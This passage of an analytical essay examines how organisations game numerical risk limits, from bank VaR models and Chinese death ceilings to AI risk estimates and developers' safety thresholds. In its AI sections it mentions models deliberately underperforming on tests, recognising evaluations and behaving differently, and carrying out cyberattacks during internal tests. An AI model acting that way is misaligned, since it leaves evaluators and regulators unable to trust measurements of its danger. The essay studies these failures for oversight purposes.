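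This is much clearer evidence of gaming than the bank statistics, because the emails show what people wanted the new model to do. The case also shows that risk numbers can serve as warnings. The subcommittee concluded that if the bank had acted on the existing measures, it could have limited the losses and perhaps prevented them. It blamed early trading profits for making risk managers complacent. The low VaR may have added to that complacency, but the managers had already ignored the warning when VaR was high.

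### A floor under the models

The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's risk estimate. JPMorgan had sent its regulator copies of emails about the new model in January 2012, but the regulator had asked no questions.

The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, added a "stressed" VaR so that banks also have to consider market conditions worse than those of a recent calm year. It later decided to base capital for trading losses on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which, unlike VaR, distinguishes a loss of $51 million from one of $5 billion. Supervisors still use VaR breaches to check the models. Mariathasan and colleagues point out that expected shortfall depends even more than VaR on how much past data a bank uses, so that choice, one of the most useful for a bank that wants a low figure,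 still matters.

In 2017 the committee also agreed on an "output floor". A bank's own models may not reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total on which its capital requirement is based, below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. If the standard method leads to a requirement of $100 million and the bank's model leads to $60 million, the bank needs $72.5 million. Lowering its estimate further would not reduce the requirement. But a bank whose honest estimate would lead to a requirement of $95 million can still cut that requirement by $22.5 million by choosing a lenient model. The floor also limits how far the requirement can fall for a bank whose trading is very safe, and Colliard's warning about minimum requirements applies here too.

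For losses from fraud, system failures and similar causes, the committee replaced banks' models with a single standard method. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed that large American banks also stop using their own models to set capital for loans, but continue using them for trading. The European Union began to phase in the output floor in January 2025, but American regulators had not adopted the 2023 proposal by the end of 2025. Regulators therefore still use banks' own estimates, but have limited how much a bank can gain from them.

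The main alternative to banks' models also uses numbers, but regulators set them. Before 2007 regulators put loans into broad categories and applied the same charge to every loan in a category. A bank could not lower the charge by adjusting a model, but it also got no reduction for lending to the safer firms in a category. The German results suggest that banks' models, though more precise, lost much of their advantage because supervisors could not detect biased estimates.

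### Death ceilings in Chinese provinces

In 2004 the Chinese government gave each province "death ceilings", yearly limits on different kinds of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling hurt provincial officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings. They found that in every category, far more reported totals were just below the ceiling than just above it.

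A break like this is hard to explain by better safety alone. If a province has about 1,000 accidental deaths a year and they happen independently, chance will typically move the total up or down by about 30. Improving safety might lower the average, but it would not let officials choose whether the year ended at 998 deaths or 1,003, as someone who controls the records could. Officials might also have closed dangerous mines for the last few weeks of a year when the count was close to the limit, which would have saved lives and produced a similar pattern. Fisman and Wang call the break only "suggestive of manipulation".

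They also found evidence that the program may have improved safety. Reported accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. City officials were closer to the factories and roads, so they may have been better able to prevent accidents. But they were also closer to the records, and the same incentives gave them a reason to hide deaths, so the larger drop could reflect underreporting rather than fewer deaths.

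To find out, researchers need a count by people whose careers don't depend on it. For road deaths, Chinese health departments provide a rough one, because they keep records separate from those of the police. *Examining Road Traffic Mortality Status in China* cites a comparison in which the police count was about 50% lower, and adds that the two sources also disagree about the trend. *Evaluating the Impact of Criminalizing Drunk Driving on Road-Traffic Injuries in Guangzhou* suggests that the police may have underreported crashes to meet annual reduction targets, so it uses records from a source that had no such target. It also gives a more innocent reason for the gap, that the police counted only crashes on the public roads they were responsible for.

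The World Health Organization (WHO) makes its own estimates. *World Health Organization's estimates of death related to road traffic crashes* sets them beside the official figures:

| WHO report | Deaths China reported | WHO estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 70,134 | 275,983 |
| 2015 | 62,945 | 261,367 |
| 2018 | 58,022 | 256,180 |

China's reported road deaths fell by 17% between the first and last reports, while the WHO's estimate fell by 7%. If the WHO is right, roads became safer, but by less than the official figures suggest. However, the WHO's estimates come from a statistical model that may have errors, and other countries also report far fewer deaths than it estimates. Nigeria reported about an eighth of the deaths that the WHO estimated in 2018. The size of China's gap is therefore weak evidence that the ceilings led to manipulation. The break in reported deaths is stronger evidence,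 because it occurs exactly where officials' careers were at stake.

### From daily losses to AI catastrophes

A bank that understates its VaR by a fifth will probably have enough breaches within a year to attract scrutiny. An AI developer with a limit on the chance of a catastrophe would face almost no such check. Like the chemical plant in the earlier example, it could be well over its limit and still very probably go a decade without a catastrophe.

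The banks' distortions may have been small partly because supervisors could check the results. Banks understated their risk by around 20–30%, while honest experts on rare catastrophes can differ by a factor of ten or more. An AI developer could therefore choose a much lower estimate without an obviously unreasonable assumption. A bank can hold less capital whenever it reports a lower VaR, but a developer would be tempted mainly when its estimate was just above the limit, as with the $100 million license.

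The German study's method is more promising for AI than the daily back-test because much of it did not require waiting for defaults. A regulator could ask several developers and outside analysts to estimate the same hazard, then see whether those with money at stake give lower figures. It could also compare a developer's official estimate with the one it uses to buy insurance or set its security budget, much as Behn and colleagues compared default estimates with interest rates. A difference would give the regulator something specific to investigate, though it would not prove dishonesty, since people may define the hazard differently.

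JPMorgan's experience suggests that when a developer changes how it estimates risk, the regulator could require it to report the old and new figures side by side for a while. The regulator could adjust the limit if the new method gives systematically lower results, and the developer should not be able to end a breach by switching methods. With both figures, everyone would see how much of any fall in reported risk came from the change of method, though not which method was right.

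A regulator could also adopt an equivalent of the output floor by requiring certain safeguards for every very capable model, however low the developer's risk estimate. A conveniently low estimate could then save the developer only part of the cost of safety. As with banks, this would sometimes impose unnecessary costs on developers whose systems really were safe.

The death ceilings suggest that a limit on the number of serious AI incidents, which regulators might prefer to risk estimates, could also be gamed. A developer couldn't hide a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, but it could record a near miss as a routine software fault, especially if one more incident would stop a release. The limit would work better if someone outside the company decided what counted as an incident and had access to the original records.

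## How numerical estimates of AI risk are made

Analysts estimate the harm that criminals do with AI by combining scattered data with experts' judgment, because nobody has a record of that harm comparable to the years of daily prices that banks use to estimate trading losses. The research group SaferAI published one of the leading attempts in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts supplied figures for only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small company.

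### A ransomware gang and a small company

The analysts began by choosing scenarios. Sorting attackers by skill, targets by industry and attacks by type gave 560 combinations in their example. They dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking power grids, along with near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to make little difference. They favored attacks that had been common in the past.

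In the ransomware scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a flaw in a public web application, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom, typically about $100,000. The second step breaks the yearly damage from all such attacks into four factors:

yearly damage = number of groups × attacks per group per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

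The analysts calculate the chance of success by dividing an attack into stages, such as getting in, running malicious code and moving to other computers, and multiplying the chances of completing each one. They assume that the group must succeed at every stage. Without AI, a group has a 60% chance of getting in and then a 50% chance of running its code. If it had a 40% chance of completing everything else (an invented figure), 12% of attacks would succeed.

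The third step is to estimate every factor for a baseline world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The data come from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press. Criminals rarely publicize their failures and victims often hide successful attacks, so published figures for the same quantity can differ widely. Each baseline model had one outside expert reviewer. To test whether reviewers would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and they concede that seeing a finished model may pull a reviewer's own estimates toward it.

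### From test scores to attacks

Hardly anyone has measured how much more often criminals succeed when they have AI, so the fourth step is to find indirect evidence. Murray and colleagues considered two dozen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and kept two. Cybench has about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has about 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither tests how well an AI can deceive people, although some of the nine attacks begin with a deceptive email.

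In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for a series of hypothetical AI systems. They might be told to assume that a certain puzzle is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, then asked how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI would be to get into the company's network. This lets them consider systems that nobody has built yet.

To apply the answers to a real system, the analysts have to match its test score to a task, which is awkward because AI systems don't solve tasks in strict order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result they knew of came from a version of OpenAI's Codex, which found five of the flaws with three attempts at each. Those five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a difficulty ranking of 47 tasks, produced mostly by a language model. The analysts added the ranks to get 113, then looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose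 ranks added up to no more than 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, they treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.

Codex had solved only two of those 14 tasks, as well as three much harder ones. If the analysts had counted solved tasks, they would have placed it at task 5, and if they had used the hardest one it solved, at task 41. The human experts had considered only five of the tasks, so for them the analysts used the hardest of those five below task 14. They give that task's rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is right, they should have used task 3 under their own rule. Three ways of converting a Cybench score agreed much better. The analysts also warn that the BountyBench results left out newer models, so the estimate probably understated what AI could do even at the time.

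### Nine experts

When data are scarce, researchers can estimate probabilities through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for questioning specialists. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware model had ten factors and five tasks for each, so every expert had to answer 50 questions. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and gave a second set of estimates.

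Much of the disagreement was about how criminals behave. Some experts thought AI would bring new groups into ransomware. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier, since the gang LockBit had required new partners to deposit one bitcoin. Some expected AI to find more damaging data and extract larger ransoms, while others thought ransoms depended on what the victim could afford. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating.

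The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no upper limit.

Experts tended to give wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, but some were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. The analysts found that the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The experts who disagreed confidently weren't necessarily wrong, since the whole group could be far from the truth.

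Two experts gave answers that looked odd. One, asked about attackers with AI, gave a figure a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because they had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, though the tasks ranged from easy to hard. This second expert may have thought it through, since someone who believes ransoms depend only on the victim's finances should give the same figure however capable the AI is. But with nine experts, one careless answer is a ninth of the evidence, and readers who see only the average would not notice it.

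For the other eight scenarios, which had no human panel, the analysts asked Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented security experts, and one real expert checked the results for implausible values. The analysts could compare Claude's estimates with human experts' on the ransomware model, though nobody knows which were closer to the truth. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of how much AI would multiply the total damage was in places more than ten times Claude's.

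### One figure from four uncertain factors

The last step combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of estimates for yearly damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, the average estimated damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task.

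In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI of the 2025 level seemed to reduce the damage. Claude's explanation was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the analysts also found a statistical cause in their results. For quantities such as damage, they calculate the average as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack without AI most likely costs the victim $100,000 but could cost anything from $10,000 to $1 million. The average is $235,000. If Claude's estimate for an attack with AI is most likely $150,000, and certainly between $100,000 and $200,000, the average is $150,000. The most likely damage has risen by half, but the average has fallen by about a third, only because the range is narrower.

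Multiplying uncertain factors also makes the total much more uncertain than any one of them. Suppose an analyst expects 200 groups to make 10 attacks each a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is then $100 million a year, but each of these four factors could be three times higher or lower. If the errors are independent, some will probably cancel out. The combined uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is then √4, or 2, times that of one factor, so the total could be off by a factor of 3², or 9, in either direction. If the errors all move together, none cancel and the total could be off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

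The table assumes that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and that errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

| | Independent errors | Errors that move together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range for yearly damage | $11 million to $900 million | $1.2 million to $8.1 billion |
| Average | about $240 million | about $3.5 billion |
| Chance that the true figure is over $1 billion | 4% | 19% |

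A company could publish "$100 million a year" in either case, and readers couldn't tell which column it came from. If the legal limit were $1 billion, the chance of exceeding it could be one in 25 or almost one in five, depending on the column. Some analysts would report only a broad band, such as "between $100 million and $1 billion". That is more honest than a figure like $103.6 million, but a band whose top is ten times its bottom is still far too narrow to cover the uncertainty in either column.

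Most current models treat the factors as independent, usually without justifying it, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. SaferAI's method accounts for some of this dependence. It draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces consistently high figures. It also makes each stage depend on success at the one before. But it does not link the chance of success to the number of groups, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals.

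A flaw in the tests could make every factor too low at once. Testers may not try hard enough to find out what an AI can do, or the AI may deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it. But links between factors are difficult to add to a model. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and an analyst with little data would have to guess how strongly each pair is connected. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may then give "a false sense of accuracy".

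### What counts as one event

A probability means little until somebody defines the event. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that even a 40% chance of rain is ambiguous. It could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar past days, which differs from a 40% chance of rain at noon. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but that definition doesn't specify which event the probability refers to.

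Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance, in each conversation, of giving help that leads to a serious crime, a rate that resembles the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If people have a billion conversations with the chatbot every day, we should expect about one such crime a day, or 365 a year, even though the risk per conversation sounds negligible. For someone who uses it twice a day, the chance that one of their conversations leads to such a crime during a year is about one in 1.4 million. A company could truthfully publish whichever of these figures sounds safest, because they all describe the same chatbot.

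To keep the expected number of crimes to one a year, the company would need a risk below one in 365 billion per conversation. If use of the chatbot doubles, a fixed limit per conversation allows it to contribute to twice as many crimes. To control harm to the public, a regulator therefore needs to cap the yearly total, or at least tighten the limit per conversation as use grows.

### Inputs a developer could choose

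Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing or applying a method so that a system falls into a legal category with lighter requirements. The AI Act makes this possible. It treats systems in certain sensitive areas as high-risk, but lets a company exempt its own system by judging that it poses no significant risk, and the European Commission has not specified how to calculate that risk.

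A developer using SaferAI's method could understate the risk by choosing which scenarios to model. For example, it could leave out the most dangerous attack and report accurate estimates for nine others. Even careful analysts can model only some of the ways an AI might cause harm, and participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current estimates were in effect lower bounds.

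The baseline matters when a limit applies to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some alternative. If criminals with AI would do $150 million of damage a year, the AI adds $50 million against a baseline of $100 million, but only $10 million against a baseline of $140 million. Because data on ordinary cybercrime are poor, a developer might be able to defend either baseline. It could also compare its model with a world in which criminals already use a rival's AI, which would make the added risk look even smaller.

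A developer could also pick a benchmark on which its system does badly, or a favorable way of converting the score, as the different placings of Codex show. The choice of experts and how their answers are summarized can matter just as much. Suppose nine experts say that AI will multiply the damage by 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 2, 3, 10 and 20. The average is 4.7 and the middle answer is 2. Without the two most worried experts, the average would be 1.7. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the human experts' answers were so lopsided that the average damage lay above the middle half of the simulated results, so reporting the middle result would have made the risk look considerably lower.

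Simulated experts make it easier to game a risk estimate, because a developer can rerun a language model with new instructions in minutes and keep the lowest result. Publishing every run or fixing the instructions in advance would limit this.

An honest analyst has to make all these choices too, and they don't all lower the estimate. Murray and colleagues assume that criminals can get around an AI's safeguards and that defenders don't improve, both of which raise the estimated damage. They also say they may have underestimated rare but enormous losses. A regulator who sees a low estimate therefore can't tell from the figure alone whether the developer was gaming the limit. Recalculating the estimate with other reasonable inputs would help. If it stays below the limit under nearly all of them, the developer's choices hardly affect whether the limit is met.

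### Should anyone decide by these numbers?

SaferAI argues for explicit estimates because other people can challenge them and check them later, and this reasoning applies to each factor as well as to the total. If one expert expects AI to double the number of ransomware groups and another expects no change, others know which question to investigate. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think security companies should be able to detect that rise. They also hope to publish predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. These experiments could check individual factors, but a rise in real attacks would be hard to attribute to AI while criminals and defenders are also changing their methods.

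The same team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures yet. It thinks they are more useful for comparisons, such as judging which stage of an attack defenders should concentrate on. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models can produce different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent most of it. Enforcing a limit is more demanding because it requires a cautious upper estimate, which a model that covers only part of the danger can't provide. Several SaferAI researchers, including Murray, co-wrote the report, so these reservations come partly from people who want the method to succeed.

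Only people who can see the model can see where others disagree with it. Some workshop participants wanted to publish its general structure but share detailed scenarios and figures only with trusted technical bodies, because the details could help attackers. This precaution is sensible, but it would prevent most outsiders from checking the inputs a developer is most likely to manipulate, so much would depend on who the trusted reviewers were. The report says that an organization should not both work for a developer and audit it. It also suggests studying random assignment of evaluators, which was part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

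*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in the autumn of 2024, before SaferAI published its method. They generally agreed that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a risk threshold, and that reliable ways of estimating those risks were lacking. They also thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The survey does not show that any company had underestimated risks for this reason. Its questions may also have encouraged participants to see thresholds as desirable, although some still doubted that they were the right tool.

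A company might use SaferAI's method to follow the advice of Koessler and colleagues, who recommend using a risk limit mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose experts estimate that an AI that could solve only the first of five test tasks would cause $50 million in damage a year, and that the damage would double with each harder task, reaching $800 million at the fifth. If society will accept up to $400 million a year, the developer must add safeguards before it releases a model that can solve the fifth task. Anyone who can run the test can then check whether a model has reached that threshold.

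The threshold is only as accurate as the estimate it is based on. If the experts' figures were four times too low, damage would reach $400 million at the second task, and the developer could release, without extra safeguards, models that solved the third and fourth. Using a threshold gives a developer fewer chances to choose a convenient estimate, because nobody has to make a new one for every release. But a mistake in the original estimate would affect every release until somebody revised the threshold.

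## Thresholds and risk reports at AI developers

A company can understate a risk to get under its limit only if it has set one, and most AI developers haven't. In December 2025, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 developers. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would accept, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine scored below 10%. None of the 12 says what chance of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such harm.

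Researchers therefore have almost no way to observe whether a limit on the probability of catastrophe would lead AI companies to game their estimates, but they can observe how companies treat their existing thresholds, most of which concern what a model can do.

SaferAI's scores warrant some caution. The group recommends that developers state risk limits in numbers, so it gives higher scores to policies that do. It scored whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it. A score like 22% also looks more exact than the graders' judgments can have been. Policies also change after they are scored. Anthropic, which had the highest overall score at 34%, rewrote its policy two months later.

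### xAI's limits on test answers

xAI comes closest to a numerical pass mark. Under its August 2025 risk framework, it may release a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. The model must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as the truth.

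These limits apply to behavior in a test, so they are proxies for risk. xAI wants to prevent events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and an answer rate doesn't measure how likely those events are. If a model has a 5% chance of answering each time, and the attempts are independent, someone who rewords a dangerous question 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The rate also depends on which questions xAI asks. A model that answers 8 out of 100 would fail, but if testers added 100 crude requests that any model refuses, its rate would drop to 4% and it would pass. A model may also act differently when it recognizes a test, and Anthropic concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

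A numerical limit is still easier to check than a phrase like "meaningful uplift", which SaferAI found in several policies without a definition. An outsider with the same questions could repeat the test and compare results, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. xAI can't just publish the questions, because developers could then train models to refuse those and little else. An outside body could keep a secret set of questions and change it regularly.

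### Pressure from inside Anthropic

The most detailed inside account of pressure on a threshold comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched levels of AI ability with required safeguards. Two of the thresholds that models had not yet reached were the ability to substantially help a state weapons program and the ability to dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach them within two years. Karnofsky understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point, and saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years.

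In February 2026 he wrote that declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He described an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky led the policy change that his account supports and had argued for it for about a year, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. But an employee has little reason to invent an embarrassing fact about his employer, and the pressure he describes is what we would expect from the example of the $100 million license. His assurance that every call was reasonable is weaker evidence, because people who judge under pressure may not notice its effect on them.

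Anthropic acted differently when the safeguards required for crossing a threshold were within reach. In May 2025, staff resolved their doubt in favor of caution and activated stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, because they could no longer make a good case that the company's model posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky wrote that nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomized trial. Neither threshold was a probability, so the difference seems to come from how burdensome it was to cross each one.

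Even so, according to its change log, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, when the standard was about to apply. The change excluded theft by any sophisticated insider. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Karnofsky thinks that stopping skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available, and he may be right. But relaxing a requirement in the month you first have to meet it resembles what NASA did with its turbine-blade rule. Anthropic made a smaller change of this kind in 2024, after it finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would prevent rushed, poorer tests. The company did at least disclose both changes.

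### From acceptable risk to published risk

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. In version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still the newest in early December, the company argues that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It therefore no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors do.

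| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Implied pause in development and release | No promise to pause; the company explains its decision in a risk report | The same, with a reminder that it may still choose to pause |
| Security against state-backed theft | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry | Recommended for the whole industry |
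| Threshold for automated AI research | Automating an entry-level researcher's work; a second threshold for dramatic acceleration | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or a doubling of progress plausibly due in large part to AI |

Doubling the rate of progress is more demanding than it sounds because gains multiply. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which more computing power and better algorithms together make training nine times more effective. At double that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

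Anthropic's earlier promise to pause always had exceptions, which Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing toward catastrophe. The second let it do so if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pause as a firm commitment, and Anthropic did not correct them.

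Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that staff can describe a risk more honestly when a bad result doesn't commit the company to doing something it finds unacceptable. Colliard argues similarly for making banks' capital requirements less responsive to reported risk. Critics reply that in removing the temptation to misdescribe risk, Anthropic also removed a restraint. A company that may release a dangerous model after describing the danger has less reason to hold the model back.

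Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to view it more positively. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or explain away. They also value the new reports, which cover some models used only internally. They welcome the published list of safety goals too, though Anthropic sets those goals and, as they point out, judges its own progress.

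### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's assessments should have become franker after February 2026, and the August 2026 risk report is a useful test of that. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor of 2 mattered because the policy's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on a doubling of progress.

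The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

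Nobody appears to have altered the estimate, and anyone with access to the private report could read it alongside the doubts stated there. But the public version replaced the uncertain figure with a statement of whether it was above or below a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

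METR's later measurements show that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means little. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model ability had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a range of probabilities on a logarithmic scale, there is nearly a 40% chance that the true figure was at least two. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A company could therefore defend 1.4 if it wanted to stay below the threshold, or a much higher figure if it wanted to raise an alarm.

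Under the policy, it also matters whether AI caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, but called that estimate very uncertain. Even with good access, an independent evaluator had to rely partly on its staff's opinions.

Anthropic had already relied on staff opinion in February 2026, when it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Its evidence included a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. If 10% of all staff had thought it could, a random sample of 16 would still have had about a 19% chance of including none of them. Employees also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic admitted that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

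Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold. Anthropic had been planning the rewrite for much longer than two weeks, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided the model was below the threshold. Both facts weigh against the possible criticism that Anthropic moved the threshold just as a model reached it.

Later events are also hard to explain by suppression alone. In November 2026, two weeks after METR published its findings and shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, the company announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety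 and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Nine months earlier, Karnofsky had doubted that such a policy would lead any leading developer to slow down significantly on its own. The pause suggests that a company can act without a binding rule. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and the pause applies to general release, while the danger from automated research arises largely inside the company.

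### What "very unlikely" adds up to

When Anthropic introduced its risk reports, it said they would "quantify risk" across its released models, but the main claims in the August report are in words. In one part of the argument, Anthropic gives four reasons to doubt that a model has severe harmful aims that show up in most situations and that nobody has noticed. It says two of the reasons make such aims "unlikely" and the other two make them, or a milder form, "somewhat unlikely". It concludes that such aims are "very unlikely".

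That conclusion depends on how far the reasons overlap. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone starts at 50%, and that either of the stronger reasons alone would lower the probability to 15% and either of the weaker ones to 30%. If the four reasons are independent, they lower it to about 0.6%. If they all rest on the same evidence, such as tests that a model could recognize, it stays at 15%. Many readers would call the first figure "very unlikely" and some would say the same of the second, but the two differ by a factor of 26. The report then describes catastrophic harm from such a model as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If that means a 60% chance of preventing the harm, the remaining risk is between about one in 440 and one in 17.

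Percentages would be no more accurate than the words, but they would show readers how much depends on the overlap.

Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after incidents that included cyberattacks by its models during internal tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Verbal ratings like these can reflect bad news, but a reader can't tell from them whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

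The report also revealed a failure in the ASL-3 safeguards themselves. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, for 11 months, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off in 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models. That is about 400,000 a day. Anthropic downgraded the verdict in its own February report. The number doesn't show how many contractors asked for anything dangerous, and it may have been very few. But the episode shows that a company can believe it meets a standard stated in words while much of its activity doesn't meet it. Regular counts of how much traffic the filters covered would probably have exposed the gap sooner.

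These disclosures fit Karnofsky's prediction that the new reports would be franker, though they don't prove it. The models also became more capable during those months, so an honest assessor might have raised the ratings under either policy.

### Ten small increases

SaferAI found clauses on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists, in OpenAI's policy and the older version of Anthropic's. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor's model had similar dangerous abilities and weaker protection, since its own model would then add little danger. The criterion in Meta's policy is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model can't do if a rival's model enables it too.

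The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If criminals can already get the same help from a free model, withholding another one may protect nobody. But small increases in risk can compound when companies repeat the comparison. Suppose a company releases ten models, each 10% riskier than the last. After the tenth, the risk is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was before the first, so a risk of one in 1,000 a year becomes about one in 385. No release looked much worse than the one before, just as each flight with a damaged O-ring made the next seem normal to NASA.

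Two competitors can reach the same result faster. If each compares its new model with the other's latest and accepts a 10% increase, they need only five releases each. Neither has to act recklessly, and both can truthfully report that their models add little to the danger from models already on the market.

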